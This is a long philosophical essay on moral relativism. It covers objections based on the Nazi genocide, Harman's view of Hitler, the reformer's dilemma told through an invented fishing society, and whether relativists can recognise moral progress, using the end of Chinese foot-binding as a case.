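Critics can revise the objection so that it also applies to appraiser relativism. They can argue that if relativism is true, nothing is absolutely wrong, meaning wrong whatever anyone's standards are. Since the Nazi genocide was absolutely wrong, they conclude, relativism is false.

Relativists reply that this begs the question, since anyone who accepts that the genocide was wrong absolutely has already rejected relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that they are right in one sense, but adds that critics may be making the more sophisticated point that we have more reason to accept the intuition about the genocide than any argument for relativism. G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world in a similar way, saying he was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in their arguments. If plausible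 premises lead to an incredible conclusion, it can be reasonable to reject a premise.

This argument is very strong against agent relativism. The critic needs only the premise that the genocide was wrong, which doesn't assume that moral truth is absolute and so doesn't beg the question. To resist the argument, the agent relativist has to rely on some other claim, such as that relativism best explains why moral codes differ. Kagan thinks we can explain the differences by factors such as which religion became dominant or which morality served the powerful. Societies have also disagreed about whether the earth is flat, and nobody concludes that its shape varies from place to place. It would be strange to be more confident that the relativist's explanation is right than that the genocide was wrong.

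Appraiser relativists agree that the genocide was wrong and dispute only that it was absolutely wrong. We may be less sure that it was absolutely wrong than that it was wrong. In Wright and Pölzler's surveys, the wording of the question strongly affected how many people counted as objectivists about selling children, though presumably almost everyone thought it was wrong.

Stace could not easily insist on the word. A reviewer in The Spectator (1938) observed that he had already rejected absolute and independent values, so he had to argue from relativism's unwelcome consequences, for example that the criminal is neither better nor worse than the saint. An appraiser relativist need not accept that consequence, because the saint is better by our standards.

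Critics can say that we are also certain that the Nazis were mistaken and did not merely have different standards, and this intuition is powerful. Appraiser relativists can call the Nazis mistaken, but they have to add that the Nazis could say the same of us with equal truth. People who cannot believe this have a good reason to reject appraiser relativism. Others may think this implication sounds worse than it is, because it gives us no reason to condemn the Nazis any less.

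### Limits on which codes can be true

Stace's position was closer to that of some later relativists than his attack on relativism suggests. *The Concept of Morals* grants that morality has grown out of human nature and is relative to it, but Stace denied that it is also relative to each social group. On this view, a code can be wrong for human beings even if a whole society accepts it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the British philosopher Philippa Foot later combined a similar view with a limited relativism. She thought that the concept of morality limits what can count as a moral code, and that common features of human nature limit what a good life can be. She concluded that some moral truths are objective, including that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong. Other moral judgments might be true by one society's standards and false by another's, as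 may judgments of beauty. Foot could therefore accept even the revised objection's premise that the genocide was wrong absolutely.

Wong also rejects premise 1, since he thinks a code has authority only if it meets his universal constraints. Which constraint the Nazi code violated is less obvious. A more promising candidate than the requirement to promote cooperation is one that Fricker includes in her list of Wong's conditions, that a morality must be justifiable to the people it governs. Nobody could have justified the Nazi code to German Jews who knew the facts. The cooperation requirement is not enough by itself, because a majority can cooperate effectively in murdering a minority.

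But the Nazi regime took away German Jews' citizenship in 1935, years before the mass killing began. If "the people it governs" means only the recognised members of a society, a government can satisfy the constraint by first revoking its victims' membership. To rule out genocide reliably, the constraint has to protect everyone in the society's power, including the people of countries it has conquered.

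Foot and Wong can each condemn the genocide by appealing to the part of their theory that applies to every society. A relativist who thinks that all moral truth depends on local standards therefore cannot give this reply.

### Harman on Hitler

Harman's reply depends on a distinction between kinds of moral judgment. In a 1975 article, reissued in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), he limited his relativism to what he called inner judgments. These are judgments that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. He argued that we make them only about people whom we think the relevant moral considerations could motivate. He gave the moral "ought" four places:

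*Ought (A, D, C, M)*

In Harman's formula, A is the agent, D is a type of act, C is the considerations that bear on the case, and M is the agent's motivating attitudes. The formula means roughly that, given C and M, the best reasons support A's doing D. Speakers usually leave M unstated because they assume that they share it with the agent and the audience. Harman suggested that M consists of intentions to keep an implicit agreement, provided that others intend to keep it too. An act may be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another, just as a dog may be large for a chihuahua but not for a dog in general.

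One of Harman's examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His assignment is to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we told him he ought not to do it, he would laugh. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that killing Ortcutt would be wrong of him, because that implies our moral considerations carry some weight with him. We can still call him a criminal and send the police after him.

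Harman treats Hitler in the same way. To say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews sounds odd to him, and "too weak", because Hitler's actions showed that considerations against the killing could not move him. Harman denies that the oddness comes from the size of the crime, since Stalin also murdered millions. If we imagine, as an admirer might, that Stalin dreaded those deaths but went ahead because he feared an even greater disaster, we can naturally say that he ought not to have done it. Harman still says that Hitler was evil, that what he did was wrong and that it should never have happened. None of these is an inner judgment, so none implies that Hitler had a reason to stop. Harman can therefore accept premise 4 as a judgment about the killing, while denying that it was wrong *of* Hitler to order it.

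Fricker finds this absurd. She thinks Hitler is a paradigm case of someone we can judge morally, and that a morality that doesn't apply to evil people is not a morality at all. Harman's view also has strange implications when we compare perpetrators. A camp guard who was sickened by the killing presumably shared some of our attitudes, so we can say that it was wrong of him to take part. We may be unable to say this of a guard who enjoyed it. Harman could reply that we can call the second guard evil, which is a harsher judgment. But the second guard also did what he ought not to have done, and it is hard to see why his enthusiasm should spare him that criticism.

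The linguistic evidence is doubtful too. If someone praises Hitler's treatment of the Jews, "No, it was wrong of him" is a natural reply. Perhaps saying "It was wrong of Hitler" sounds weak in other conversations only because nobody in them doubts it.

In 1975 Harman left open whether some moralities are objectively better than others, so he did not explain what makes it true that Hitler was evil. In 1996 he compared moral frameworks to the frames of reference physicists use to measure motion, none of which is privileged. He also proposed that a relativist can call an act "WRONG", in capitals, to express approval of standards that forbid it. This allows relativists to condemn Hitler without qualification, but a Nazi can use "WRONG" in the same way to condemn whatever Nazi standards forbid.

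Max Hocutt argued in 1986 that Harman's defence needed supplementing because it did not show how outsiders can criticise a society's conventions. According to Ressler, Hocutt thought relativists can do this without a transcendent standard by appealing to "the interests of the people involved". For example, they might argue that the atrocities were ultimately against the Nazis' own interests.

The regime did end in ruin, but that was because it lost the war, and the genocide would have been no less terrible if its perpetrators had prospered. The victims' interests are a much better basis for criticism, though a Nazi will ask why they should count. If they count because our standards include everyone's interests, Hocutt's reply is a form of appraiser relativism, but if they count regardless of anyone's standards, it is no longer relativist. The appeal to interests may still persuade people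 in practice, because many who accept a cruel convention care about those it harms and do not know how much it harms them.

### Distant societies and blame

Some people who readily condemn the Nazis hesitate to judge societies remote from their own. Mary Midgley, a British philosopher, attacked this hesitation in a 1981 essay. Her example was *tsujigiri*, a supposed custom among medieval samurai of testing a new sword by trying to cut through a passer-by with one blow. Midgley argued that if we say this was right for a samurai but would be wrong for us, we assume that Japanese society as a whole approved and that the passers-by would generally have consented to be cut in half. Neil Levy, whom Fricker quotes, adds that a relativist who accepts the custom lets the samurai decide what counts as morality for everyone.

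Midgley opposed what she called moral isolationism, the view that we cannot understand other cultures well enough to judge them. If that were true, she argued, we could not praise them either, and they could not criticise us. We would also find it hard to judge our own society, since we do so partly by comparing it with others. Someone who defends the samurai by citing their discipline and sense of honour is already giving outsiders reasons for a favourable judgment, and must allow that there may be reasons for an unfavourable one. This is a good answer to people who refuse to judge because they feel ignorant, but it does not refute a relativist who claims to understand the samurai and thinks their standards were simply different.

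Williams agreed with Midgley about living societies but made an exception for some past ones. As Fricker explains, he called his view the relativism of distance. Two outlooks are in real confrontation if people who hold one could adopt the other and live by it. Otherwise the confrontation is only notional. Williams held that all confrontations between present-day cultures are real, but we cannot live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. He thought that we appraise outlooks mainly to decide how to live, so he considered it inappropriate to call these past outlooks right or wrong. His view still allows us to condemn the Nazis, since people can adopt their outlook and some do.

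Williams also made an exception for justice, which he thought we could apply even to distant societies. We can therefore call ancient Greek slavery unjust. But he argued that most free Greeks saw slavery as necessary rather than just, and that their way of life left little room for the question of whether it was just. He thought it senseless to insist that they should have seen it as we do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether being unable to adopt an outlook should stop us from calling it unjust. Fricker adds that Williams's condition is so demanding that almost every past outlook fails it, and that we also use moral judgments to make sense of the past. She would keep these judgments, but she thinks it is inappropriate to blame people whose time and culture left them unable to form the relevant moral thought. For example, a schoolmaster who caned boys when his whole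 society regarded it as good discipline may have done wrong without being to blame, but a teacher who does the same today is to blame because we now know that caning is abusive.

This gives a more plausible result for Hitler than Harman's test does. Like anyone else in his society, Hitler had learned that mass murder is wrong. Because that idea was available to him, we can blame him whether or not it could motivate him. A soldier who had been in the Hitler Youth since he was ten is a harder case. His upbringing may reduce his blame, but it does not make what he did less wrong.

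### Intervening

Whether to stop people is a separate question from whether to condemn or blame them. A government may be sure that a massacre abroad is wrong and still stay out because an invasion would kill more people. People can also have reason to intervene without condemning anyone. Harman imagines beings from outer space who care nothing for human life. He thinks it would be odd to say that it was wrong of them to attack us, but we would resist and, if necessary, destroy them.

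An agent relativist could have supported the war against Germany on the ground that the British code required it, but would also have to accept that the Germans acted rightly if their own code required them to fight back. An appraiser relativist in Britain could say that the British were right to fight and the Germans wrong. In both cases, the reason for fighting comes from the British code, not from relativism.

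Wong's justification principle protects fewer Nazis than it might seem to, because much of their case for the genocide rested on falsehoods, such as the claim that Jews had caused Germany's defeat in 1918. But a Nazi who still hated Jews after every falsehood was corrected might, like the raiders from the Hills, have no reason to accept any justification for stopping him. The self-defence exception that the principle needs must therefore also cover outsiders who defend a regime's victims.

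## Does relativism make moral reformers wrong by definition?

A society's own members, as well as outsiders, sometimes condemn what it accepts. American abolitionists attacked slavery in their own country, and most people now think they were already right long before the law or majority opinion agreed with them. Critics argue that relativists cannot say this, because if a society's code determines what is right there, anyone who rejects the code is mistaken, however good their reasons.

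### The argument

In an imaginary fishing society called the Harbour, the moral code rests on two fundamental standards: nobody has to answer for what someone else did, and everyone who works for a catch gets a share of it. The people of the Harbour also accept a practice that violates both. When a fisherman dies in debt, his creditor takes his children and makes them work on the creditor's boat, without a share, until they have paid off the debt. Hardly anyone has noticed the conflict. But Hanne, who mends nets, says the practice is wrong and hides children who run away.

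Simple cultural relativism leads to a verdict on what she says:

1. An act is right if and only if the code of the agent's society permits it.
2. A society's code is whatever its members in fact accept.
3. The people of the Harbour accept that creditors may take debtors' children.
4. So creditors who take the children act rightly.
5. Hanne says that they act wrongly, so what she says is false.
6. If she persuades enough people, the code will forbid the practice, and the same words will be true.

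Nothing about the children, the work or the debts changes between steps 5 and 6. The argument uses only one fact about the practice, that people accept it, so the argument applies to every reformer who condemns something their society's code permits.

Simple cultural relativism faces the reformer's dilemma. If right means what the accepted code permits, Hanne is wrong until the code changes in her favor. If she can be right before then, some other standard applies and simple cultural relativism is false. Other relativists can accept that, as long as the other standard also belongs to some group or person rather than to everyone.

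The argument is standard in ethics textbooks. In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, James Rachels imagines a South African in 1975 who wonders whether apartheid is morally correct. If relativism is true, he only has to check whether the policy conforms to his society's code. In *A Critique of Ethical Relativism*, Louis Pojman (2001) calls the difficulty "the problem of the reformer" and connects it with civil disobedience. He thinks that people who break unjust laws need a universal moral law to justify doing so, and that without one their dispute with the state is only a struggle for power. In *Pojman's Arguments Against Conventionalism*, Lee (2004) summarizes one of Pojman's premises as the claim that moral reformers are always wrong if relativism is right. "Always" is too strong, because a successful reformer stops being wrong at step 6.

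The label "reformer's dilemma" comes from Christian apologetics, or at least was in use there by the 1990s. Moreland (1997), in *J.P. Moreland on Relativism*, an extract from his book *Love God With All Your Mind*, writes of "a problem known as the reformer's dilemma", which suggests that he did not coin it. He argues that relativism makes a virtuous reformer such as Gandhi or Martin Luther King logically impossible, because anyone whose views are at odds with society's code is by definition immoral. But on the relativist formula, Hanne's opinion is false, and she acts wrongly only if the code forbids what she does. Some codes permit dissent, and under such a code a reformer who only makes speeches would be mistaken but blameless.

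Hanne also hides runaways, which the Harbour's code presumably forbids. *Cultural Relativism* (Tilley 2000) describes a reformer of this kind, someone who peacefully resists norms of racial discrimination. We think such a person furthers morality by challenging entrenched practices. Under agent relativism, challenging those practices works against morality, so "to be a moral reformer is to fail to be a moral reformer".

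Tilley does not think that every relativist faces this paradox. He defines cultural relativism broadly, as the view that no moral judgment is valid for all cultures. This leaves open what in a culture makes a judgment valid for it, so buying veal might fit a culture's norms and still be wrong for its members. But a relativist who says this has to explain what, other than the accepted norms, makes it wrong.

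### "Everyone here accepts it, but it is wrong"

In a linguistic version of the argument, a relativist claims that "wrong" simply means "forbidden by our code". On that definition, Hanne contradicts herself when she says "Everyone here accepts it, but it is wrong". She is saying that the Harbour's code both permits and forbids the practice, which is like calling someone a married bachelor.

Tilley tests the claim that "morally right" means "in accord with the norms of my culture" with the example of a woman who says that racism accords with her culture's norms but is not morally right. Whether or not we agree with her, she has not contradicted herself, so the two phrases cannot mean the same thing. He also imagines two Alaskans arguing about whether it would be right for them to go herring fishing. Telling them that people in their culture fish for herring would be useless, because they already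 know that and are arguing about something else.

This is strong evidence about what the words mean, because the creditors understand what Hanne is saying even though they think she is mistaken. But a relativist can give up the claim about meaning and keep the formula, presenting it as a discovery about what makes acts right. Chemists likewise discovered that water is H₂O, and someone who denied it in 1700 would have said something false but not contradictory. On this view, Hanne's sentence makes sense but is still false, so the relativist avoids only the linguistic version of the dilemma.

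### Appealing to the society's own standards

If an act must be customary to be right, but being customary is not enough, as Tilley suggested, then Hanne can be correct when she condemns the creditors' practice. She has more trouble defending anything new. Nobody else in the Harbour hides runaways, so on this view hiding them cannot be right. And if taking a dead man's children is wrong, but every customary way of dealing with his debts involves it, then nothing people in the Harbour could do about those debts would be right. The suggestion also leaves open what else an act needs to be right.

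The society's fundamental standards could fill that gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what people think their moral code says from what its fundamental standards imply. If the standards determine what is right, there can be moral truths that nobody in the society has recognised. Kagan makes the same point about language. The rules of grammar depend on a language's speakers, but those speakers can still share a misunderstanding of what the rules permit. On this view, step 2 of the argument is false. Hanne is right from the first day, even if she is alone, because taking the children makes them answer for their father's debt and denies them a share of the catch.

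One of Tilley's examples shows why a relativist should want to appeal to the standard behind a norm, not just the norm itself. In an imagined culture, people burn every family's first-born child at the age of two because they believe that nothing else will make plagues less frequent. A member of the culture studies disease and discovers that the burning has no effect. If accepted norms alone determine what is right, she should dismiss her discovery as morally irrelevant, which is absurd. But if the standard behind the norm determines what is right, and that standard permits such a sacrifice only to save lives, she has shown that the burning is wrong.

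The political theorist Michael Walzer made this kind of argument central to his account of social criticism. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), he describes the "connected critic", who shares a society's values and holds its members to them. One of his models is the biblical prophet Amos, who told the Israelites that they had broken their covenant with God by oppressing the poor. Amos condemned foreign nations too, but mainly for atrocities in war, and did not hold them to Israel's laws. Walzer also thought that rulers have to claim their power serves everyone, because they want people to see it as legitimate, and that critics can then demand that they live up to the claim.

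Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, gave a speech of this kind in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852, after the local women's antislavery society invited him to speak for Independence Day. He praised the principles of the Declaration of Independence and told his largely white audience, "This Fourth July is yours, not mine." He declined to argue that human beings are entitled to liberty, because Americans had already declared it. Defenders of slavery could still deny that enslaved people were fully human, and Douglass answered them using the slaveholders' own laws. He said Virginia had seventy-two crimes for which a black man could be put to death, and only two of them carried the same penalty for a white man. He argued that by punishing slaves for crimes, slaveholders had admitted that slaves were responsible moral beings.

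Hanne can argue in the same way. A creditor might say that the children are answering for their own debt, because it passes to them with the family name. She can reply that when a man steals an oar and dies, nobody punishes his son for the theft. The people of the Harbour treat responsibility as personal except when creditors profit from treating it as inherited.

But people can disagree about what their fundamental standards imply, and abolitionists did. Douglass called the American Constitution a "glorious liberty document". William Lloyd Garrison, his former mentor, thought it protected slavery and publicly burned a copy in 1854. In the *Dred Scott* case in 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney held that "all men" in the Declaration of Independence was never meant to include black people.

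If the majority's reading of a standard is correct, the accepted code again determines what is right, and Hanne is wrong. If the morally best reading is correct, we need a further standard to determine which reading is best. A relativist's most promising answer is to choose the reading that best fits everything else the society's members judge and do, much as a grammarian chooses between two statements of a rule. This favours Hanne as long as inherited debt is an isolated exception. But each generation that accepts the exception adds evidence that it was always part of the standard, so her case weakens the longer the practice lasts.

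### Other groups and personal standards

Suppose Hanne also belongs to a smaller group, a chapel whose members refuse to take children for debt and help those who run away. An agent relativist can say that she acts rightly, by the chapel's code, when she hides a child. But her complaint is about the creditors, who are not members of the chapel. They act rightly by the Harbour's accepted code, so her criticism of them is still false, even though her membership justifies her own conduct. The first person to object to a practice may also have no such group to join.

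It is also unclear why the chapel's code should apply to her rather than the Harbour's. Kagan describes a man who is an American, a Hindu and a member of the Mob, and considers several rules for deciding which code he should obey. None of them helps Hanne much:

- **The largest group.** This is the Harbour, so she is wrong.
- **The smallest group.** This favours the chapel, but four creditors who form a club can use the same rule to justify themselves.
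- **Whatever the codes agree on.** The Harbour and the chapel disagree about taking children, so there is no answer to the question she has raised.
- **The group she identifies with most.** This lets her choose the chapel, and lets everyone else choose too.

Pojman thinks the freedom to choose one's group would defeat relativism. A hit man could identify with Murder, Incorporated, and students who want to cheat in exams could found a fraternity called Cheaters Anonymous. If two people can make a morality, he sees no reason why one person can't. Relativism about groups then becomes subjectivism, the view that moral truth is relative to each individual. Relativists could answer that only some groups count, perhaps those that bring up children and regulate most of life. That would exclude Cheaters Anonymous, but it might also exclude the chapel.

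Appraiser relativism seems more promising because it uses the standards of the person judging, but Tilley's version doesn't help the reformer, since it takes those standards to be the norms of that person's culture. Hanne's culture is the Harbour, so what she says is still false, as is any other moral criticism that people make of their own culture's norms. A foreigner whose culture forbids the practice could say the same thing and be right.

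The standards help Hanne only if they are her own. Westermarck held a view of this kind. *Subjectivism*, a chapter in a published series of Gifford Lectures, explains that he rejected the theory that moral judgments express the community's feelings. On that theory, a reformer who denounced her community's practices would be expressing the community's feelings, when she obviously feels the opposite. Westermarck thought a sincere moral judgment expresses the feelings of the person who makes it, so Hanne can speak truly even if nobody agrees with her.

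The creditors speak just as truly when they approve. *Subjectivism* points out that Westermarck's view also makes people almost infallible about morality, since they can hardly mistake their own approval for disapproval. This does not fit the way many people become reformers. Suppose Hanne approved of the practice until a creditor took her nephew. She would probably say that she had been blind. On Westermarck's view, her old and new judgments were both true when she made them, and only her feelings have changed. A relativist could avoid this by appealing to Hanne's fundamental standards instead of her current feelings. She may have believed all along that nobody should suffer for another person's failings, and only now have seen that this rules out the practice.

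### Proposing a new code

Kagan suggests another reply for a reformer who attacks the code itself. Her claims are false at first, but she can appeal to other values and sentiments her compatriots share. If she changes enough minds, the code changes and her claims become true, just as an ungrammatical way of speaking becomes grammatical once enough people adopt it.

A relativist can go further and deny that Hanne says anything false even at the start. On this view, she knows what the Harbour's code permits, and when she says "Taking children for debt is wrong," she is proposing a different code, as someone might propose a motion at a meeting. Her statement is neither true nor false because it is a proposal.

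This describes much of what reformers do, since they want people to change how they live as well as what they think. But Hanne also says that it was wrong to take the children who worked on the boats twenty years ago, and nobody can propose a rule for people to follow in the past. She also argues that if it is wrong to take the children, it is wrong to pay the men who catch the runaways. She isn't proposing anything in the "if" clause, yet "wrong" seems to have its usual meaning there.

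The people at the meeting will also ask why they should adopt her motion. If the accepted code determines what is right, she cannot truthfully answer that the present practice is wrong. She can say that it embitters the children or conflicts with other things her neighbours care about, and these reasons may persuade them. But Hanne thinks the Harbour's rule about debt is a mistake, whereas people who help to change a rule of grammar seldom think that of the old rule.

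### When the fundamental standards support the practice

Now suppose the Harbour had different fundamental standards, under which a family is responsible for the debts of all its members, living or dead, and the whole catch belongs to the owner of the boat. Taking a debtor's children follows from these standards, and nobody is mistaken about the facts, but Hanne still says it is wrong.

American history offers a partial parallel. In March 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, told an audience in Savannah that the founders of the United States had been wrong to assume the equality of races, and that the new government's cornerstone was the opposite belief. Douglass could use the Declaration of Independence against people who claimed to honour it, but it was much less useful against someone like Stephens, who openly rejected its principle of equality.

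In the changed Harbour, an appeal to fundamental standards fails. Rachels granted that relativists can say a reformer such as King acts for the best when his society is failing to live up to its own ideals. But he added that they cannot let a reformer challenge the ideals themselves, which on their theory are correct by definition. Walzer accepted something close to this in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), where he held that a society is just if its members live by their shared understandings. In a caste society whose members really shared a belief in hierarchy, justice would therefore support inequality. Walzer thought a visitor could properly try to convince its members that their beliefs were false, but until they were convinced, their own understandings would determine what justice required.

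If custom is not sufficient for rightness, Hanne can still be right, but something besides custom must count against the practice, and the Harbour's standards no longer do. Her chapel's standards can still justify her own conduct if the fundamental ones differ from the Harbour's. She can also still propose a new code. She has fewer shared values to appeal to, but she can take her neighbours to see the children at work, and sympathy may move those she cannot convince by argument.

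The change does not affect appraiser relativism based on personal standards. The practice is wrong by Hanne's standards, whatever the Harbour's are, so she speaks truly. The drawback is still that the creditors also speak truly by their own standards.

Wong's pluralistic relativism may also help Hanne. He thinks every morality must allow people effective agency, and a child who spends years working off a dead man's debt has little of it. Hanne could therefore be right about the practice even though every local standard supports it, but only because of one of Wong's universal constraints.

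The changed society also casts doubt on the relativist's appeal to fundamental standards in the original society. Douglass condemned slavery in the name of the Constitution, but also in the name of humanity and the Bible. It is hard to believe that he would have thought slavery right if the Declaration had endorsed it. He may have quoted American principles because his audience accepted them, not because he thought they made slavery wrong. A relativist can reply that reformers are not experts on the nature of moral truth and may misunderstand why their claims are true. That is possible, but the relativist then defends Douglass's verdict on slavery while rejecting what he probably thought was the deepest reason for it.

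### Whose code is it?

Both versions of the Harbour have a single code that everyone can identify. In real societies people disagree, and relativists have to say how much agreement a code requires. Kagan compares moral codes to Mexican Spanish, whose rules hold because speakers largely, though not unanimously, agree about them. Where agreement is too weak, he suggests, relativists might say that morality has no answer for that society, or that whatever the code does not forbid is permissible. Neither result suits a reformer. If Hanne persuades half the Harbour, morality will either permit taking the children or have no answer about it, even though she has more support than ever before.

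Someone also has to say what the code is. Santa Clara University's *Foundations of Ethical Judgment* asks who could speak legitimately for a culture if there are no independent standards. If it is whoever speaks for the majority, reformers are again wrong by definition. Religious leaders could do it instead, but their authority rests on a claim to universal truth, and a relativist who denies that such truth exists has to treat religion as one more local custom. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), raises a similar problem for anthropologists, who have to decide which members of a culture, if any, can represent its basic moral principles. In the Harbour, for example, a visitor who asked about the code would probably talk to the people who own boats.

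In her essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin describes how the French government quietly allowed immigrant men to bring more than one wife into the country during the 1980s. When reporters eventually interviewed the wives, many of them from African countries, the women said they had found polygamy barely tolerable at home and found it unbearable in France. Officials thought they were respecting a culture, but in effect they had respected the wishes of its husbands. Okin concluded that women must take part in any negotiation over a group's rights, especially young women, since older women often help to enforce the rules.

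Even if everyone agreed on what the code was, dissenters could ask why it binds them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two answers a relativist could give. The first is that the authoritative standards are those that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept. But then it is unclear why only members count, and not all reasonable and well-informed people. The second is that the members have agreed to the standards through some kind of bargaining. In most real societies, a few people would have held great power over the others in the bargaining. The weak may have been prudent to agree, but that does not obviously give the strong any moral authority over them. And if standards bind people only because they have agreed to them, it is hard to explain why people should keep their agreements.

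Okin raised a related objection to Walzer in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). If one group dominates another, the dominated may have grown up believing that their position is just, so their agreement is poor evidence that it is. If they instead reject the dominant view, the society has no shared understanding for a critic to interpret. The Harbour's indebted children fit one description or the other. A relativist could borrow Wong's condition that a morality must be justifiable to the people it governs. Dissenters would then have a strong case in both versions of the Harbour, but it would again rest on a universal constraint.

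Moody-Adams doubts that any culture is as uniform as the changed Harbour. She thinks customs last because individuals keep them going, often through "affected ignorance", choosing not to know what they could easily find out about the harm they cause. If she is right, most reformers can appeal to people, doubts and half-acknowledged principles in their own society, so internal criticism is available more often than the invented case suggests. Simple cultural relativism would also be harder to apply, because a society divided over its basic principles has no single code to put into the formula. In his 1998 article, Tilley examined twenty-four formulations of cultural relativism and found none that was at once clear, plausible and faithful to what its leading defenders wanted to say.

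## Can a relativist believe in moral progress?

Suppose Hanne wins and the Harbour stops taking debtors' children. Her grandchildren will probably think their society has improved. A relativist can agree that the Harbour's code has changed, but may find it hard to explain why the new code is better.

### The objection

Critics often make the point with slavery. The standards that Americans accepted before the Civil War permitted it and the standards they accepted afterwards did not, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objection, a relativist can report moral change but not moral progress. The same reasoning applies to any practice that a society comes to reject:

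1. By the old code, the practice was right.
2. By the new code, it is wrong.
3. The change was progress only if the new code is better by a standard independent of both codes.
4. If relativism is true, there is no such standard.
5. So if relativism is true, the change was not progress.

The objection applies only to changes in the norms themselves. Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, points out that a person or a whole society can also become better at following an existing code. She quotes Annalisa Coliva and Sebastiano Moruzzi, who argue that on a relativist view a change in norms is "a mere change of preferences".

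Some relativists accept the conclusion. In *Moral progress*, a survey of recent work, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) cite Richard Shweder among those who think talk of moral progress makes no sense, because cultures share no frame of reference for morality. Sauer and his co-authors agree with most philosophers that progress is possible in principle. A relativist who shares that view has to reject step 1, 3 or 4. The end of foot-binding in China is a good test of the replies, since hardly anyone now regrets it and historians know a good deal about how it happened.

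### How foot-binding ended

For most of the last thousand years, many Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet. They usually began when a girl was between five and eight, bending her smaller toes under the sole and tightening bandages until the arch bowed. The pain lasted for years, infections were common, and the women walked with difficulty for the rest of their lives. The custom began among the elite and spread until, in many regions, a girl with natural feet had little hope of a respectable marriage.

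In *The Honor Code* (2010), his account of how foot-binding ended in China, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah stresses that the arguments against it were old. The Manchu emperors had tried to ban it in the seventeenth century, and in an early nineteenth-century novel Li Ruzhen had described a male merchant's agony when the women of an imaginary country bound his feet. In Appiah's view, what changed at the end of the nineteenth century was the connection between foot-binding and honour. Small feet had brought honour to a family, but after a series of military defeats, educated Chinese men began to see them as a disgrace to the nation. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei complained to the emperor that foreigners laughed at China because of them. Appiah distinguishes honour from morality, but he thinks honour can move people to do what they already had moral reasons to do.

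Reformers also needed a way for families to stop. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that foot-binding was a convention that no family could safely abandon alone, because its daughters would not find husbands. Missionaries and Chinese reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, about 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet, but families there had stopped binding by about 1919. In parts of the south-west, the custom lasted into the 1950s.

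### Applying values people already held

A relativist can reject step 1 by arguing, as in the reply that helped Hanne, that the society's fundamental standards condemned the practice all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this reply for American slavery. On this view, progress means applying existing values more fully.

Foot-binding fits this account quite well. Mothers who bound their daughters' feet generally wanted them to have good lives, which gave them a reason to bind while the marriage convention held. Once enough families had joined the associations, the same concern became a reason not to bind. Chinese reformers could also quote the *Classic of Filial Piety*, which teaches that we receive our bodies from our parents and must not injure them.

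But the families who bound feet also valued female seclusion and marks of high rank. If these values were as fundamental as concern for daughters, the old code did not clearly condemn foot-binding, and its end was partly a victory of some Chinese values over others. It also matters whose values made up the code, since critics had attacked the custom for centuries while most families kept it. Critics of relativism often assume that a society's code is whatever the majority accepts. Michael Wreen's *Moral Relativism and Majority Rule* (2019), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among recent discussions of progress, is about the connection between relativism and majority opinion.

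Later codes are not automatically better on this account, because a society can also drift away from its values. If concern for daughters was always a reason to reject the marriage convention, the spread of foot-binding from the court to the villages was a decline. But the account provides no way to judge changes in the fundamental values themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that every apparent case of progress came from applying values people already held.

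Michele Moody-Adams's related view allows for more change. *Moral Progress and Education* explains that, on her view, people make moral progress when they come to understand moral concepts more fully and show this in what they do. The paper argues that her view does not presuppose moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or feels. In *The dynamics of moral progress* (2019), Julia Hermann likewise defends progress without realism, but she pays more attention to social practices and insists that progress is always local. A Chinese father who came to see that cherishing a daughter rules out crippling her would have made progress in Moody-Adams's sense. A relativist who borrows her view still has to explain why his new understanding is fuller and not merely different.

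### Judging by present standards

An appraiser relativist can instead reject step 3, because comparing two moral codes doesn't require an independent standard. Our standards condemn crippling children, so by those standards the new Chinese code is better than the old one.

This gives the right verdict on foot-binding, but perhaps too easily. Sodoma imagines a society that could change in either of two opposite directions, and whose members would afterwards call either change progress. Suppose the Chinese reformers had lost, and a rival movement had made foot-binding compulsory for every girl. People who grew up under the new rule might have pitied their ancestors for tolerating peasants with unbound feet, and by their own standards they would have been right. Sodoma quotes Charles Larmore's worry that judgments of progress may amount to "applauding others in proportion to their having happened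 to think like us".

On this account, a society declines when it moves away from the standards of whoever is judging, so a later code can be worse than an earlier one. We can think that China became worse when foot-binding spread and better when it ended, because we judge both changes by our present standards. Someone who rejects the values of their own time can also think that their society has declined. But people who fully accept their society's current code will always rank it at least as high as any earlier code, and they would have done so whatever the current code had turned out to be.

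In *Friends with the good*, Pérez Navarro (2023) defends relativism against the charge that relativists cannot rationally speak of moral progress. He thinks a judgment of progress is rational only if we regard the earlier moral claims as simply false and are open to changing our own minds later. He argues that relativists can do both if they hold that a moral claim is true or false relative to the context of the person assessing it, which need not be the context of the person who made it.

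A mother in 1850 might have said that it was right to bind her daughter's feet. If "right" meant "right by the code of my society", her claim was true, and people who later rejected foot-binding were not correcting a mistake of hers. But if the truth of her claim depends on the context of assessment, it is false when we assess it, and we can say that it was already false in 1850. If our standards change, we may have to say the same about something we believe now.

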